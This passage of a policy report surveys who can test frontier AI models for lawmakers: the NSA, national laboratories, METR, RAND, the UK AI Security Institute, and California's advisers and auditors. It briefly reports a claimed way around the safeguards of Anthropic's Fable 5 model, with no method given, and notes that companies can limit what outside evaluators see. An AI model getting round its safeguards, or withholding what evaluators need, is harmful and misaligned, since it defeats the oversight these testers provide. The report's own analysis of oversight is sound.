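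Some lawmakers want the NSA to do much more. In November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could get 30 more, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Gottheimer said outside testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

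His point about clearances also supports using the laboratories, but he and Lawler chose the NSA. Their bill covers help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The NSA specializes in codes, communications and computer security, so it would probably need the laboratories or other agencies for questions about weapons.

### The Energy Department's part

The June order gives the Energy Department no named role. It directs the lead agencies to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could include the department, but they are not required to.

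The department has a larger role under the national security memorandum that President Trump signed three days later, and it belongs to the TRAINS taskforce. So it can take part in testing through CAISI or its own partnerships with companies, while other agencies decide which models the June order covers.

National laboratories were also among the first to regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after a dispute in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and didn't justify withdrawing the models. It then cut off public access to both models worldwide because it could not reliably separate foreign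 users from American ones. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 companies, agencies and laboratories on June 26 and dropped the controls four days later.

Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the legal basis for the controls. They also needed to settle whether the weakness was serious, a technical question on which the administration and Anthropic disagreed, and each had a decision to defend. A laboratory with access to Fable 5 could have measured how often the method worked and on which kinds of request, but Congress had no arrangement for ordering such a test or receiving the result.

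### Company scientists and private evaluators

Company scientists can answer questions that outsiders can't, such as how a model performed during training or which safeguards its makers considered and dropped. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI systems might within two or three years help many more people carry out biological attacks. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, introduced their bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department two years later, though the hearing alone may not have persuaded them.

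In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. An executive who asks for limits on his own product deserves some extra attention, as did the laboratory directors who expressed doubts about their sponsor's policy in 1999. But a large company can also gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. The laboratories and the Academies can help lawmakers separate the company's technical claim from the policy it wants.

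METR's staff test AI models for abilities that the national laboratories have studied less, including the ability of AI agents to carry out long tasks on their own. METR has reached lawmakers partly through company policy. In 2023 it helped develop the idea of a written policy in which a developer says what safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Anthropic and other companies adopted such policies, and California later required large developers to publish similar documents.

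Private evaluators such as METR need the companies' permission to see unreleased models. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. A company could therefore describe itself as independently tested even if the evaluator saw only part of what it wanted to see. A lawmaker should ask METR what it could not examine, as well as what it found. METR has no special legal access to nuclear secrets, so the weapons laboratories are still needed for work that involves them.

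RAND resembles the laboratories in that several of its divisions are federally funded research centers. It can add analysis of strategy and policy to technical evidence. Its president, Jason Matheny, testified before the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2023 about AI's risks to national security. RAND depends less on AI companies than a private auditor might, but its donors have drawn criticism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risks, gave it more than $15 million in 2023.

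That December, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties sent NIST a letter objecting to its plans to fund outside AI safety research. They said that work in the field was often self-referential and lacked proper expert review. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive the funding. Zoe Lofgren signed the letter, so doubts about AI safety researchers have not come only from opponents of regulation. An Academies committee could help by having experts from other fields examine the research.

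Lawmakers can also ask people they already know. In November 2026, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After an AI incident, the caucus is meant to assess the causes through its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence agencies. These contacts could explain an incident within hours, well before any laboratory or committee could, but the first to answer may work for the company whose system failed.

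### Britain and the international report

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates AI models as a government body outside the American political system. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. Congressional aides can read this published work without a security clearance, and members of either party have less reason to suspect that the White House edited it. But the institute works for British ministers, whose priorities may differ from those of Congress, and companies decide whether to give it access to their models.

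The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who testified beside Amodei in 2023, leads the report. The report reviews existing research on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways to reduce those risks. The Academies do similar work, but the report has two advantages for AI. It covers loss of control, and it has been updated between yearly editions.

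They still need other people's tests, including those of the laboratories. The report may also carry more weight with Democrats than with Republicans because it is international. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators, Democrats gave international bodies more weight than Republicans did. California's expert group cited the report in its advice to the governor, which gave the report a way to reach state lawmakers without going through Congress.

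### State advisers and auditors

California has the closest state equivalent to an arrangement between the laboratories and the Academies. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that state lawmakers helped establish in 1988, places scientists in legislative offices and organizes expert studies. Its partners include the Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Sandia and SLAC laboratories. A 2013 state law required an independent study of hydraulic fracturing, which the council and Lawrence Berkeley completed together in 2015. The council could arrange a similar study of AI tests, with laboratory staff supplying measurements and outside experts reviewing them.

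California used a separate expert group for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead new work on the subject. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended more openness from developers, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and outside assessment of models. It did not endorse a particular bill.

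State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then expanded his new bill, SB 53, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. This is a clearer path from AI safety advice to law than any the laboratories or the Academies have had in Congress. It was easier partly because the governor who commissioned the advice also decided whether to sign the bill, and his party controlled the legislature.

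The expert group finished in less than nine months, much faster than the Academies' study of the future of work. It still relied on two elected members of the National Academies, Li and Chayes, and it drew on published research rather than running its own tests.

Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from California's SB 53 before passing it. But in 2026, California and Illinois adopted laws that rely on private auditors. An auditor can visit a company regularly and examine records that a state agency might lack the staff to read. Neither the laboratories nor the Academies now do this for state governments. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one.

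Auditors also need a standard to apply. GAO and the Academies both found no accepted measure of a model's cyber abilities, so two competent auditors could use different tests and reach different results. The laboratories could develop tests for weapons risks, and an Academies committee could judge whether an audit method was sound enough for a state to require.

Congress may decide how long these state experiments last. The draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois for three years. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits, followed in July. Lau and colleagues report that by late November Trahan was rewriting that bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.
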